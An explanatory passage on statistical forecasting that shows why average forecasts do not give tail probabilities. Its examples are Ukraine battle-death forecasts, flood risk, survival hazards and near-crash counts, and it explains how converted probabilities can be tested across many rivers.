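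A forecast of the average number of deaths doesn't give the chance of more than 500 deaths. PRIO (2025) published a VIEWS forecast of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, against 59,600 recorded by that point in 2025. The average would be the same if there were a 47% chance of another year like 2025 and a 53% chance of peace, or if the war were certain to continue at about half its intensity. A forecast of the full distribution gives the chance as the share of its draws above 500, but with 1,000 draws it can't represent a chance between zero and 0.1%.

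For the other targets, a formula converts the model's output into a probability. The river model uses the area of the predicted distribution's tail above the bank, the survival model uses $1 - e^{-\Lambda}$, where $\Lambda$ is the cumulative hazard over the chosen period, and the near-crash model multiplies the number of close calls by the chance that one is a crash. Each probability depends on the model's assumptions, which a good score on the original target doesn't test. For example, a regression can predict ordinary river peaks very well and still be wrong about the probability of a flood by a factor of five.

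The converted probability can only be tested against real events, and one river has too few. The chance of 40 years without a flood over a 5.5-metre bank is 95% under the normal distribution and 77% under the heavier-tailed one, so a record with no floods barely helps to choose between them. Across 40-year records from 100 similar rivers, the expected number of floods is about 5 under the normal distribution and about 26 under the heavier-tailed one. Those records would show which distribution is more accurate, provided the rivers don't all flood in the same storms.
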